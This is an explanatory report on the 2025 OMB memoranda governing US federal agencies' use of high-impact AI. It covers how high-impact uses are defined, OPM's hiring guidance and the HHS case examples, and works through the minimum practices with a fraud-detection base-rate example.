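# The 2025 US federal guidance on high-impact AI and its effect on private-sector risk management

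## The budget office's rules for AI in government

On 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells US federal agencies how to operate, issued two memoranda on artificial intelligence. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets out how agencies may use and govern AI. The second, M-25-22, covers how they buy it.

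The most important part of M-25-21 covers high-impact AI, which is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for rights or safety, such as who keeps a federal benefit. Agencies must apply seven safeguards, called the minimum practices, to such AI or stop using it. Neither memorandum binds private companies directly, but many companies sell AI to the government, and some advisers expect banks, insurers and other regulated firms to copy what agencies do.

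### OMB and the force of its memoranda

Friedler and Selbst (2025) explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that OMB has a budget arm, a legislative review arm and a management arm. The AI memoranda come from the management arm, which regularly issues instructions on technology and purchasing that agencies have to follow. Friedler and Selbst call such documents "intermediate instruments", which sit between a president's broad principles and an agency's daily work. They have to be specific enough for OMB to check yet general enough to fit very different jobs. The same memorandum applies to the Department of the Interior when it uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs and to the Department of Veterans Affairs when it uses AI to assess suicide risk.

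Members of the public cannot enforce M-25-21. In a footnote, OMB limited the memo to AI that agencies use and said that it creates no rights or duties for the public. Someone who loses a benefit after an agency skipped its testing therefore has no claim under the memo, but may still have a case under discrimination law or the ordinary law on agency decisions, since OMB left existing law in place. Companies have no obligations under M-25-21 unless a contract or another rule imposes them.

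OMB relies on reporting and publicity. Agencies send it compliance plans and yearly lists of their AI uses, and post public versions online. When an agency excuses a system from one of the minimum practices, it must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of its reasons. OMB can also ask for proof of compliance at any time. M-25-21 sets no fine or other penalty for agencies that fall short. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, but the agency itself usually judges whether it does.

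Friedler and Selbst also argue that the requirements mostly concern procedure because OMB has limited capacity for oversight. Agencies reported more than two thousand AI uses in 2024, and OMB has a single technical office to oversee them, probably without specialists in medicine, policing or most of the other fields involved. OMB can readily check that an agency has written an impact assessment, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the assessment is any good.

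### From the 2020 law to the 2024 memorandum

The policy goes back to December 2020, when President Trump, near the end of his first term, issued Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in government. The order contains nine principles, including accuracy, security, transparency and accountability, and directed OMB to turn them into common policy guidance (Federal Register, 2020). As of 2025, neither President Biden nor President Trump had rescinded it (Friedler and Selbst, 2025).

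Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 the same month. The act, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum to every agency head. Congress wanted the memorandum to cover how agencies acquire and use AI, how to remove barriers to that use, and how to find and reduce discriminatory effects. Each agency would have 180 days to publish either a plan for following it or a written statement that the agency neither used AI nor expected to. OMB also had to update the memorandum at least every two years for a decade. The law therefore required guidance of this kind whoever held the White House, which largely explains why the 2025 version exists.

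OMB had not issued the memorandum when the 270-day deadline passed in September 2021. In December 2022 Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which required OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing the overdue guidance. The act also put into statute, for five years, the order's requirement that agencies keep an inventory of their AI uses and make it public where the law allows.

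President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also instructed OMB to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB published a draft two days later. The final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, came out on 28 March 2024, two and a half years after the statutory deadline. Much of its substance came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper on protecting people from harmful automated systems.

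M-24-10 sorted the AI that needed safeguards into two categories:

- **Rights-impacting AI** was AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services.
- **Safety-impacting AI** was AI whose output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

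A system could be both rights-impacting and safety-impacting, as AI used for medical diagnosis was. For either category, agencies had to assess the AI's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for disparities between demographic groups, consult affected communities, notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let people opt out and deal with a human instead. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. After that, OMB expected them to stop using any AI that did not meet the requirements, unless they had obtained a waiver or an extension of up to a year.

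### The 2025 replacement

The administration changed shortly after that deadline. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and, on 23 January 2025, signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. OMB replaced both memos entirely, 70 days after the order.

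M-25-21 took effect immediately and covers AI strategy, internal governance and safeguards for high-impact AI. According to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), M-25-22 covers purchasing, from planning a contract to closing it out, and took effect on 1 October 2025 for contracts that agencies award or renew after that date.

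The administration presented the new rules as a break with the past. In the White House (2025) release on the memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind on AI largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The text changed less than that suggests. Friedler and Selbst found the same definition of AI, the same officers and inventories, and the same basic rule that an agency must meet the minimum practices or stop using the system. Friedler helped with the 2024 memorandum, so she has some stake in its survival, but parts of the text support the finding. For example, the test for excusing a system from a minimum practice is almost word for word the same in the 2024 and 2025 memoranda.

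Dennis Hirsch, who directs a program on data and governance at Ohio State University's law school, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the overlap was greater than he had expected. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought agencies could refine what they had already built instead of starting again.

In M-25-21, OMB merged M-24-10's two categories into one, high-impact AI, with a single set of safeguards. Anex-Ries expected agencies to find this easier, since they now make one determination about each use. OMB also dropped the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to offer an opt-out, and removed the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler and Selbst read these changes as moving away from individual redress and limiting protection against discrimination to what is already illegal. They are less sure about some of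 the smaller cuts. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700 in M-24-10, and it is hard to tell which deletions were meant to change policy and which were just editing.

### Which agencies and systems M-25-21 covers

M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies develop, use or buy, or that others develop, use or buy on their behalf. "Agency" includes the executive departments, the military departments, government corporations and the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Executive Order 13960 had excluded the independent regulators. The Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission and government-owned laboratories run by contractors are still excluded.

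The definition of AI includes all machine learning, and OMB specified that no system is too simple to count. A basic statistical model such as a logistic regression can qualify if it learns from data, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses such models to score patients' health risks. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count.

M-25-21 does not govern how regulators make law or policy about other people's AI, an exclusion that matters a good deal to private companies. A banking regulator that uses a model to choose which banks to examine must follow the memorandum for that model, but when it writes rules on how banks use AI, OMB refers it to separate guidance from 2020. The memorandum also does not cover a company's AI product when an agency is investigating whether that product breaks the law. It excludes most basic and applied research too, unless the aim is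 to develop a particular application for the agency.

National security has its own arrangements, and they are easy to mix up:

- **National security systems**, broadly those for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information, are outside M-25-21 entirely. Other policy governs them, and it keeps moving. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported on a presidential directive calling for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies.
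- **Intelligence agencies** are exempt from the high-impact rules even for their other systems, though OMB encourages them to apply the minimum practices. They do not have to publish an inventory either.
- **The Defense Department** has no such general exemption from the high-impact rules. It must apply the minimum practices to AI outside national security systems, but it does not have to list its individual uses. Outsiders therefore have much less to go on when judging how it complies.

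### The offices and documents

Every agency must have a **Chief AI Officer**, a senior official who promotes AI, advises the agency's head and oversees the risks. An agency can appoint someone who already holds another post, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice. Like M-24-10 before it, M-25-21 makes the same official responsible for both promoting AI and policing it.

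Larger agencies, those required by law to have a chief financial officer, must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, and its members must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights, budgets and legal advice, among other fields. OMB chairs a government-wide council of Chief AI Officers that shares templates and examples.

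The **compliance plan** is an agency's public account of how it will meet M-25-21. Agencies must renew it every two years until 2036. The larger agencies must also publish an **AI strategy**, which covers adoption more than risk. The **use case inventory** is an agency's yearly public list of its AI uses, and is probably the most useful of the three documents for people outside government.

OMB counted most of the deadlines from 3 April 2025:

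| What agencies had to do | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Name or keep a Chief AI Officer | 60 days | 2 June 2025 |
| Convene a governance board (larger agencies) | 90 days | 2 July 2025 |
| Publish a compliance plan and, for larger agencies, an AI strategy | 180 days | 30 September 2025 |
| Update internal policies and write one on generative AI | 270 days | 29 December 2025 |
| Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI | 365 days | 3 April 2026 |

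All of those dates have passed, but officials are still working out which uses of AI the stricter requirements cover. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that some uses in hiring are probably not covered, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Three questions remain. What must an agency do once it decides that a use of AI is high-impact, and who makes that decision? How do rules that bind only agencies affect the companies that sell to them, and perhaps firms that have never sold to the government? And was a lack of federal direction really holding companies back on AI, so that the guidance met a need?

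## Which uses count as high-impact

An agency has to decide whether a use of AI is high-impact before any of the minimum practices apply. The label applies to the use rather than the product. Drafting an agency's newsletter with a language model is not a high-impact use, but relying on the same model's summaries to settle benefit claims might be.

### The definition

In M-25-21, OMB defined high-impact AI by what agencies do with its output. The output has to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action has to have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six interests:

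1. civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
2. access to jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance and other programs
3. access to essential government services or resources
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The guidance covers effects on the rights and access of organizations as well as people, so AI that decides whether a small business gets a federal loan can count as high-impact.

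An official applying the definition starts with the specific output, such as a score, a match, a summary or the movement of a robot arm, and asks what the agency does with it. The effect has to meet only one of the four descriptions: legal, material, binding or significant. Refusing someone a visa has a legal effect. Making a patient wait longer for care may have no legal effect, but it can easily be significant.

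The main difficulty is interpreting "principal basis", a phrase OMB used in both the 2024 and 2025 memoranda without defining it. OMB wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the", so a decision can presumably have more than one.

Friedler and Selbst seem right to conclude that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, but the definition changed at the margins. For rights, OMB dropped the 2024 requirement that a case concern a specific person or entity, so AI that helps choose which benefit offices to close might now qualify. For safety, OMB narrowed the wording, which now refers to an effect rather than a potential effect and omits the environment. An agency would be unwise to read much into the missing "potential", though, because elsewhere in M-25-21 OMB describes high-impact AI as AI that "could have significant impacts when deployed".

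### The 15 presumed categories

Agencies do not have to start from the bare definition every time. OMB listed 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, which fall into four rough groups:

| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (5) | Critical infrastructure and safety systems; robots and vehicles; attack and active defense; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment that could fail dangerously | Traffic control, self-driving vehicles |
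| Health care (1) | Medical devices, diagnosis, treatment, and decisions about insurance costs and publicly insured care | Software in a device that reads heart rhythms |
| Security and enforcement (5) | Access to government buildings; sanctions and export controls; law enforcement; risk assessments of foreign nationals; biometric identification in public spaces | Facial recognition of a suspect, crime forecasts, asylum screening |
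| Services, jobs and speech (4) | Benefits and other critical services; federal employment; translation that informs a decision; limits on protected speech | Detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants |

Small differences in use can change whether AI is presumed to be high-impact. Comparing a face in a crowd with a database to identify someone is in a presumed category, but unlocking a work phone with a face is not. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report phone unlocking in bulk, along with ordinary office uses such as sorting email.

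OMB never intended the list to be complete, as it explained in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to 208 public comments on the draft of M-24-10. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list, and others wanted tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both ideas because agencies do too many different things to list and the risk of a use depends heavily on its context. When commenters proposed new entries, OMB considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI that way and whether the use was concrete enough for safeguards to work.

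The 2025 list is shorter. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB removed election infrastructure and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. OMB also removed a category on adoption, child custody and child protection. AI used for these purposes can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, and access to education is one of the six interests. But an agency that decides such a use is not high-impact no longer has to document a determination.

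### How an official makes a determination

If an official determines that a use in a presumed category does not meet the definition of high-impact, the official sends written documentation of the determination to the Chief AI Officer, who keeps a central record. The Chief AI Officer does not have to approve the determination but can revisit it at any time. If the Chief AI Officer concludes that the use is high-impact, the minimum practices apply.

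This is a good deal easier than it was under M-24-10, as a comparison of what OMB required in 2024 with what OMB requires now makes clear:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, who could not delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official" |
| What the decision needs | A documented risk assessment of the particular system in its context | Written documentation |
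| When OMB learns of it | Within 30 days | On request, according to the main text |
| What the public sees | A summary of each determination and the reasons for it | The same |

The reporting schedule is a little unclear because the table of deadlines at the end of M-25-21 does not match the main text. In the table, OMB tells agencies to report determinations every year and 30 days after a significant change.

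A determination that a use is not high-impact takes less work than a waiver and removes all seven practices at once. With a waiver, the agency accepts that the use is high-impact but excuses it from one or more of the practices, and the Chief AI Officer must base the waiver on a risk assessment. An agency that finds the practices burdensome therefore has a reason to try for a determination first.

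Outsiders may not learn much about why an agency determined that a use is not high-impact. OMB promised detailed instructions on publishing these determinations, but its 2025 inventory instructions give details only on waivers. On the inventory form, agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether each use is high-impact. They answer the questions about testing, impact assessments and appeals only for deployed uses they have judged high-impact, so the public does not see those answers for other uses.

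Some agencies published their plans before they had worked out their own procedures. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) has a section headed "Determinations of Presumed High-Impact AI", but the section is mostly about waivers and does not explain who makes determinations or on what grounds. The department still had to develop "clear metrics" for judging which uses might be high-impact.

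### How much reliance is enough

Much of the argument over the definition concerns AI that helps a person make a decision. OMB addressed this in several passages of M-25-21, which support different conclusions about whether such AI is high-impact.

OMB wrote in the main text of its guidance that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. In Section 7, on how risks arise, it counted risks even where AI "merely informs" a decision. But footnote 27 allows agencies to use AI in a process that falls in a high-impact category without the AI itself being high-impact, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision.

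These passages can be reconciled, because Section 7 is about risk, and a use can carry risk without being high-impact. A use can be high-impact even if a person signs off, but some influence from the AI is not enough to make it so. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two limits, and OMB gave no threshold or worked example for them.

In 2024 OMB presumed that AI affected rights or safety if agencies used it to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, had urged OMB to keep the preface to the draft list largely unchanged so that the list would cover more than AI that directly controls outcomes. In 2025 OMB instead applied the presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category.

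Read literally, the presumption is close to circular, because it applies only after an agency has concluded that its AI is a principal basis for a decision. The only thing left to presume is that the effect is serious enough, which is rarely in doubt for a medical diagnosis or a criminal risk score. An agency that thinks its AI is not a principal basis could skip the written determination.

OMB may not have intended this. The drafting around the list is not very careful, and one sentence refers to Section 6 for a definition that is in Section 5. In the cases below, officials first check whether the subject of a use is on the list, presume the use is high-impact if it is, and only then consider whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision or action. That order is more protective because it at least leaves a written explanation.

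### OPM's interpretation for federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, published a detailed interpretation of the test on 27 August 2026. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), wrote in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that agencies may be sacrificing speed and quality by not using AI. OPM's chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr also thought the incentives were wrong, because a personnel officer who tries AI takes the blame if it goes badly, while other parts of the agency get the benefit.

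OPM consulted OMB in developing its views, but they are not OMB determinations. Agencies still have to make their own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with OPM's views.

Kupor accepts that OMB's list includes federal hiring, so an agency needs documented facts to overcome the presumption that such a use is high-impact. He argues that agencies will often have those facts. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own work justifies the decision. The decision does not rest on the AI's output, though the AI may have helped the official reach it.

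Kupor does not treat human oversight as an exemption in itself. He describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency has to identify what really justified the decision. A signature is not enough. In an appendix he applies this to seven groups of tasks:

| Task | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | An official reviews and revises the draft against the governing standards | An official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
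| Drafting qualification requirements and interview questions | The agency validates them against the actual duties of the job | The agency does not carry out and document that validation before use |
| Screening résumés and checking eligibility | An official reviews the whole application and would reach the same result from the source documents | Officials in practice just ratify the output |
| Recommending whom to refer or reject | An official traces the reasons to evidence in the application | The official's reasons only restate the AI's |
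| Scoring and ranking | An official reviews the application and can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace the score or review how the AI produced it |
| Checking a file before a final offer | The AI only flags paperwork problems for a person to follow up | The output influences the candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analyzing completed hiring | The results describe overall patterns | The agency reuses them to decide about an individual, which needs a fresh assessment |

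Kupor reminds agencies that other laws still apply to uses that are not high-impact. Agencies have to apply veterans' preference correctly, meet accessibility and privacy rules, keep auditable records, and preserve existing ways to challenge an adverse eligibility decision. He also provides a model determination form with two checkboxes and a space for a "concise explanation".

### The dispute over the memo

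Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he objected to how OPM and other agencies use "principal basis". They tend to conclude that AI is not high-impact if it does not make the decision directly. But a tool can greatly affect an outcome without making the decision, and agencies that take this approach may apply none of the minimum practices to it.

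Anex-Ries's main example was the evaluation of individual job applicants. AI can assess a candidate, write a summary and make a recommendation, all of which "pretty logically" have a big bearing on who gets the job. He wanted agencies to apply ordinary safeguards when they use such tools, not to stop using them.

OPM can reply that the test is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, not whether it influences the decision. OMB dropped the 2024 presumption's phrase "significantly influence" in 2025, and in footnote 27 it expressly allows for AI that contributes to a serious decision without being a principal basis for it. Starr gives the example of a check on minimum qualifications. The job requirements and the résumé determine the outcome, and AI that highlights the relevant lines only helps the official find them, as long as the official considers the whole application.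 OPM can also point out that its memo already treats rubber-stamping as high-impact.

This reply works fairly well for a simple check, such as whether an applicant has the required license, because an official can see the answer in the application. It is weaker where the official has to exercise judgment. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best work may shape the official's opinion even if the full application is attached. M-24-10 defined automation bias, the tendency of people to give too much weight to automated suggestions, but OMB left the term out of its 2025 definitions.

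OPM's test also does not clearly account for the word "a" in "a principal basis." Kupor looks for what justifies a decision and generally finds it in the official's review. But the official's judgment and an AI's recommendation could both be principal bases for the same decision, and Kupor does not explain why independent review by the official would rule that out.

For several tasks, Kupor requires that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. The obvious way to check this is to have some officials decide with the AI and others without it, then compare their results, but pre-deployment testing is one of the practices that a determination removes. Kupor does ask agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening through sampling, especially where the result would eliminate an applicant. This restores part of the safeguard, though each agency decides how much sampling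 is enough.

### An example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose an agency gets 10,000 applications for a few analyst jobs. An AI system scores the applications against the agency's scoring plan and ranks them. Officials then read the top 200 in full, record their own reasons and choose 20 people to interview.

The agency can probably pass OPM's test for the 200, because officials have read the source documents and can justify their choices from them. A careful reader also has a good chance of noticing if the AI overrated someone. The agency should still keep officials from simply following the ranking, perhaps by hiding the scores until they have recorded their own view.

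The agency fails the test for the other 9,800 applicants. Nobody read their applications, so the agency can't justify rejecting them on the basis of an official's judgment. The 200th-ranked application was read and the 201st wasn't, only because of the AI's score and the agency's choice to stop at 200. Losing any chance at a job is surely a significant effect on access to employment.

In Section 7 of M-25-21, OMB counts risks even when AI "silently declines to take an action" and nobody readily notices that a decision took place. That makes it hard for the agency to argue that it never made a decision about the 9,800 and simply ran out of time to read them. Section 7 does not determine whether a use is high-impact, but it suggests that OMB had this kind of unnoticed exclusion in mind.

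The agency has a better argument in the memo's section on scoring, where Kupor allows an official to review "in summary form" how the AI reached a score, confirm that it follows from the scoring plan, and certify it. The agency might then claim that the plan and the applicant's own answers justify each rejection. But nobody in this example reviewed the summaries either, and Kupor's other conditions include reviewing the full application. Reading 9,800 summaries at one minute each would take about 163 hours. Reading the applications at ten minutes each would take more than 1,600 hours, and the agency would have little use for the ranking after reading them all.

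The agency could instead read a random sample of the rejected applications. If 98 of them, or 1%, deserved a place in the top 200, a random sample of 200 would contain two of these on average and would miss all of them about 13% of the time. Sampling is a sensible way to learn how well the tool works, but it doesn't give an official a reason for rejecting the 9,600 people whose applications are still unread.

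Since one ranking determines what happens to both groups, the agency can still use the tool but should treat the whole use as high-impact and apply the minimum practices. In the memo's main text, Kupor lists résumé screening among uses that are "generally not high-impact", on the general condition that the output is not a principal basis for a decision. The details that make this example high-impact are in the appendix, which a busy personnel office may not read.

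### The refugee office's family-separation tool

HHS has given one tool, ACF Horizons, opposite labels in consecutive years. When Customs and Border Protection separates a child from a parent or guardian, the settlement of a lawsuit, *Ms. L. v. ICE*, requires it to send certain information to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of HHS's Administration for Children and Families (ACF). The information arrives as a block of free text, and some of it may be missing. ACF Horizons extracts the required items and flags any gaps.

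HHS listed the tool in its 2024 inventory as *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information* and labeled it safety-impacting. The tool runs on Palantir software and uses commercial language models. Staff do the final review and ask the border agency for missing information. HHS wrote that the data would "assist in the placement process" for the children.

In the 2025 inventory, HHS listed the tool as presumed high-impact but determined that it was not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, the department reasoned that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision with the effects OMB listed.

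The new memorandum does not account well for the change. OMB's 2024 wording on safety was somewhat broader, but HHS relied on the phrase "principal basis", which was in both memoranda.

HHS has a case, because pulling a date or a name out of a notice involves much less judgment than deciding where a child should live, and staff can ask about anything missing. However, staff are more likely to notice a blank field than a plausible wrong answer, such as an incorrect reason for the separation. By OPM's standard, the label should depend on whether the people who place the children read the original notices or only the extracted data. It is unclear from HHS's published descriptions which they read, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the margin for error with these children was "extremely low", and complained that the public gets only a two-sentence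 justification.

The refugee office had a similar tool for reports about the safety of children it had released from its care. HHS's 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, describes a plan for AI to recommend which reports staff should read first, "but not make decisions". HHS still labeled that use safety-impacting. A very similar 2025 entry covers extracting data and checking that forms are complete, with no mention of priorities, and HHS determined that it was not high-impact. If the office did drop the ranking, that determination is easier to defend. The office was getting hundreds of these reports a day and had too few people to read them, so a ranking would have affected how long children with low-ranked reports had to wait.

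## What agencies must do when they use high-impact AI

An agency with a high-impact use of AI has to carry out all seven minimum practices:

1. testing before deployment
2. a written impact assessment
3. ongoing monitoring
4. training for the people who operate the AI
5. human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. human review and appeals for the people affected
7. a way for users and the public to give feedback

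In M-25-21, OMB called these practices a baseline and encouraged agencies to add their own. It qualified several of the baseline practices with phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate", so some duties are much firmer than others.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. The agency plans to suspend payment on every flagged claim until the claimant proves it is genuine. This use is clearly high-impact, because fraud detection falls in a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact and a flag alone would stop payment. The agency gets 100,000 claims a year, one per person, and 2% are fraudulent. The tool catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

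| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

About 73% of the people whose claims the tool flags have done nothing wrong. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so even a 5% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones.

### Testing before deployment

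Agencies must develop tests and a risk-reduction plan that "reflect expected real-world outcomes", and identify the benefits they expect. If an agency cannot see a vendor's code, model or data, it must test the tool another way. It can send claims to the tool and check the answers, or give the vendor a set of claims and get the results back.

Testing is one of OMB's firmest requirements for high-impact AI, with no "where feasible" qualifier. But OMB did not set a minimum accuracy or number of test cases.

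The share of the tool's flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is among the claims used in the test. If the vendor uses 1,000 fraudulent claims and 1,000 honest ones, the tool will flag 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, so about 95% of its flags will be right. At the agency, only 27% will be right, because fraud is much rarer there. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of the agency's claims correctly, compared with 94.9% for this tool.

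The agency therefore needs a test with a realistic share of fraud, and the phrase "expected real-world outcomes" is a good argument for one. In M-24-10, OMB more explicitly told agencies to match test conditions to real use as closely as possible. It also barred them from using the AI unless the results showed that it would deliver its benefits and that they could sufficiently reduce its risks.

In the purchasing section of M-25-21, OMB also encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data. A system trained on that data may do well on the test but badly on new cases.

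### The impact assessment

Before deploying high-impact AI, the agency must complete a written impact assessment, which it then updates periodically. The assessment has seven required parts:

| Part | What the agency documents | What this could show about the fraud tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | The expected benefit compared with existing processes, using metrics or qualitative analysis | 6,700 claims picked at random would include about 134 frauds; the 6,700 flagged claims include 1,800 |
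| Data and model | The data behind the AI and its fitness for the purpose, including any information on legally protected groups | The tool learned from old fraud findings that may be unreliable |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce the harm | 4,900 honest people would have their payments suspended |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and what happens after a significant modification | The agency must check the tool again if it redesigns the claim form |
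| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings | At an hour per flag, staff would spend 4,900 hours on honest claims |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI | The reviewer asks why payments stop before anyone has read the claim |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | A named official knew the error rate and went ahead |

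The tool is about 13 times better than chance at finding fraud, but most of the people it flags have not committed fraud. It is reasonable to use it to choose which claims to read, but a flag is a very bad reason to stop someone's rent money. An agency that fills in the first and third parts honestly should notice this and change its plan.

OMB also told agencies to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". A target variable is what a model learns to predict. Nobody can observe fraud directly, so a tool that flags fraudulent claims has probably learned to predict which claims past investigators marked as fraudulent. If those investigators paid special attention to group homes for disabled people, where many claimants share an address, the tool may learn to treat shared addresses as suspicious. A test against the same records would then seem to confirm that they are.

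The independent reviewer has limited power. The agency must include the reviewer's comments in the assessment and show them to the person accepting the risk, but that person can accept it even if the reviewer objects. OMB wants risks to be accepted at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results. For the fraud tool, that might be the head of the anti-fraud unit, who knows the work well but has an interest in catching more fraud.

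Agencies can ask for more than the guidance requires. At the EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, staff who propose a high-impact use send the governance board a detailed impact assessment, a business case, a summary of the testing and the vendor's documents.

Agencies do not have to publish their assessments. In Canada, as Friedler and Selbst describe, departments answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines the safeguards they need, and they publish the completed assessment. American agencies answer nine questions about risk management in their public inventories, seven of them multiple choice under OMB's 2025 instructions. The public can learn that an agency tested its fraud tool without learning that 73% of the flags were wrong. An agency could give that figure in response to the one question that asks for a written description of potential impacts.

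### Ongoing monitoring

After deployment, agencies must carry out testing and periodic human review "where feasible". They must check for worse performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the AI, the data or the way the agency uses the system. When agencies find a problem, they must make "appropriate" changes. OMB set no interval for the human reviews, though in M-24-10 it had required one at least once a year, with new testing each time.

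The fraud tool's flags could become less reliable even if the tool itself did not change. If fraud fell from 2% of claims to 1%, the tool would make 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, and the share of flagged people who were honest would rise from 73% to about 85%. An agency would miss this if it tracked only the share of fraud caught and the share of honest claims wrongly flagged, because those would stay at 90% and 5%.

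Missed fraud is harder to monitor because the 200 fraudulent claims that the tool misses are among 93,300 that nobody investigates. The agency has to check some unflagged claims at random to estimate how many fraudulent ones the tool misses.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a model called REACH VET that identifies veterans at high risk of suicide. In its 2024 inventory entry for the model, which Friedler and Selbst reproduce, the department reported that the model's performance was declining and that it was preparing an update. It also worried that clinicians might rely too much on the score, so it showed them the risk factors behind it.

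Agencies must do a fresh assessment after a significant modification, which OMB defined as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. The software need not change. For example, if the benefits agency first used flags to choose which claims to read and later began suspending payments on flagged claims, that would almost certainly count.

### Operator training

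Agencies must give operators enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must cover the particular system and how the agency uses it. Agencies decide how often to repeat the training, but OMB did not limit the requirement to cases where training is feasible.

The most useful lesson for investigators using the fraud tool would be that only about 27% of the claims it flags are fraudulent, which would take about five minutes to teach. Investigators who hear that the tool "catches 90% of fraud" may assume that a flagged claim has a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Those who know the real figure are more likely to read the file with an open mind. In 2024 OMB also told agencies to train operators to combat automation bias, but it left that out of the 2025 guidance.

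### Human oversight and the fail-safe

Agencies must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". They must also make sure the AI has a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The reference to existing practices is odd, because an agency that has never used a fail-safe could cite that as a reason not to add one.

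OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. Waiting for a person's approval could allow the harm, so an agency has to oversee the mechanism in some other way. Benefit claims are rarely that urgent. The agency could let the tool send claims to an investigator but not stop payments, which would continue unless the investigator found evidence of fraud. As a fail-safe, it could return to choosing claims by hand whenever the tool flagged more than, say, 10% of a day's claims, compared with the usual 6.7%.

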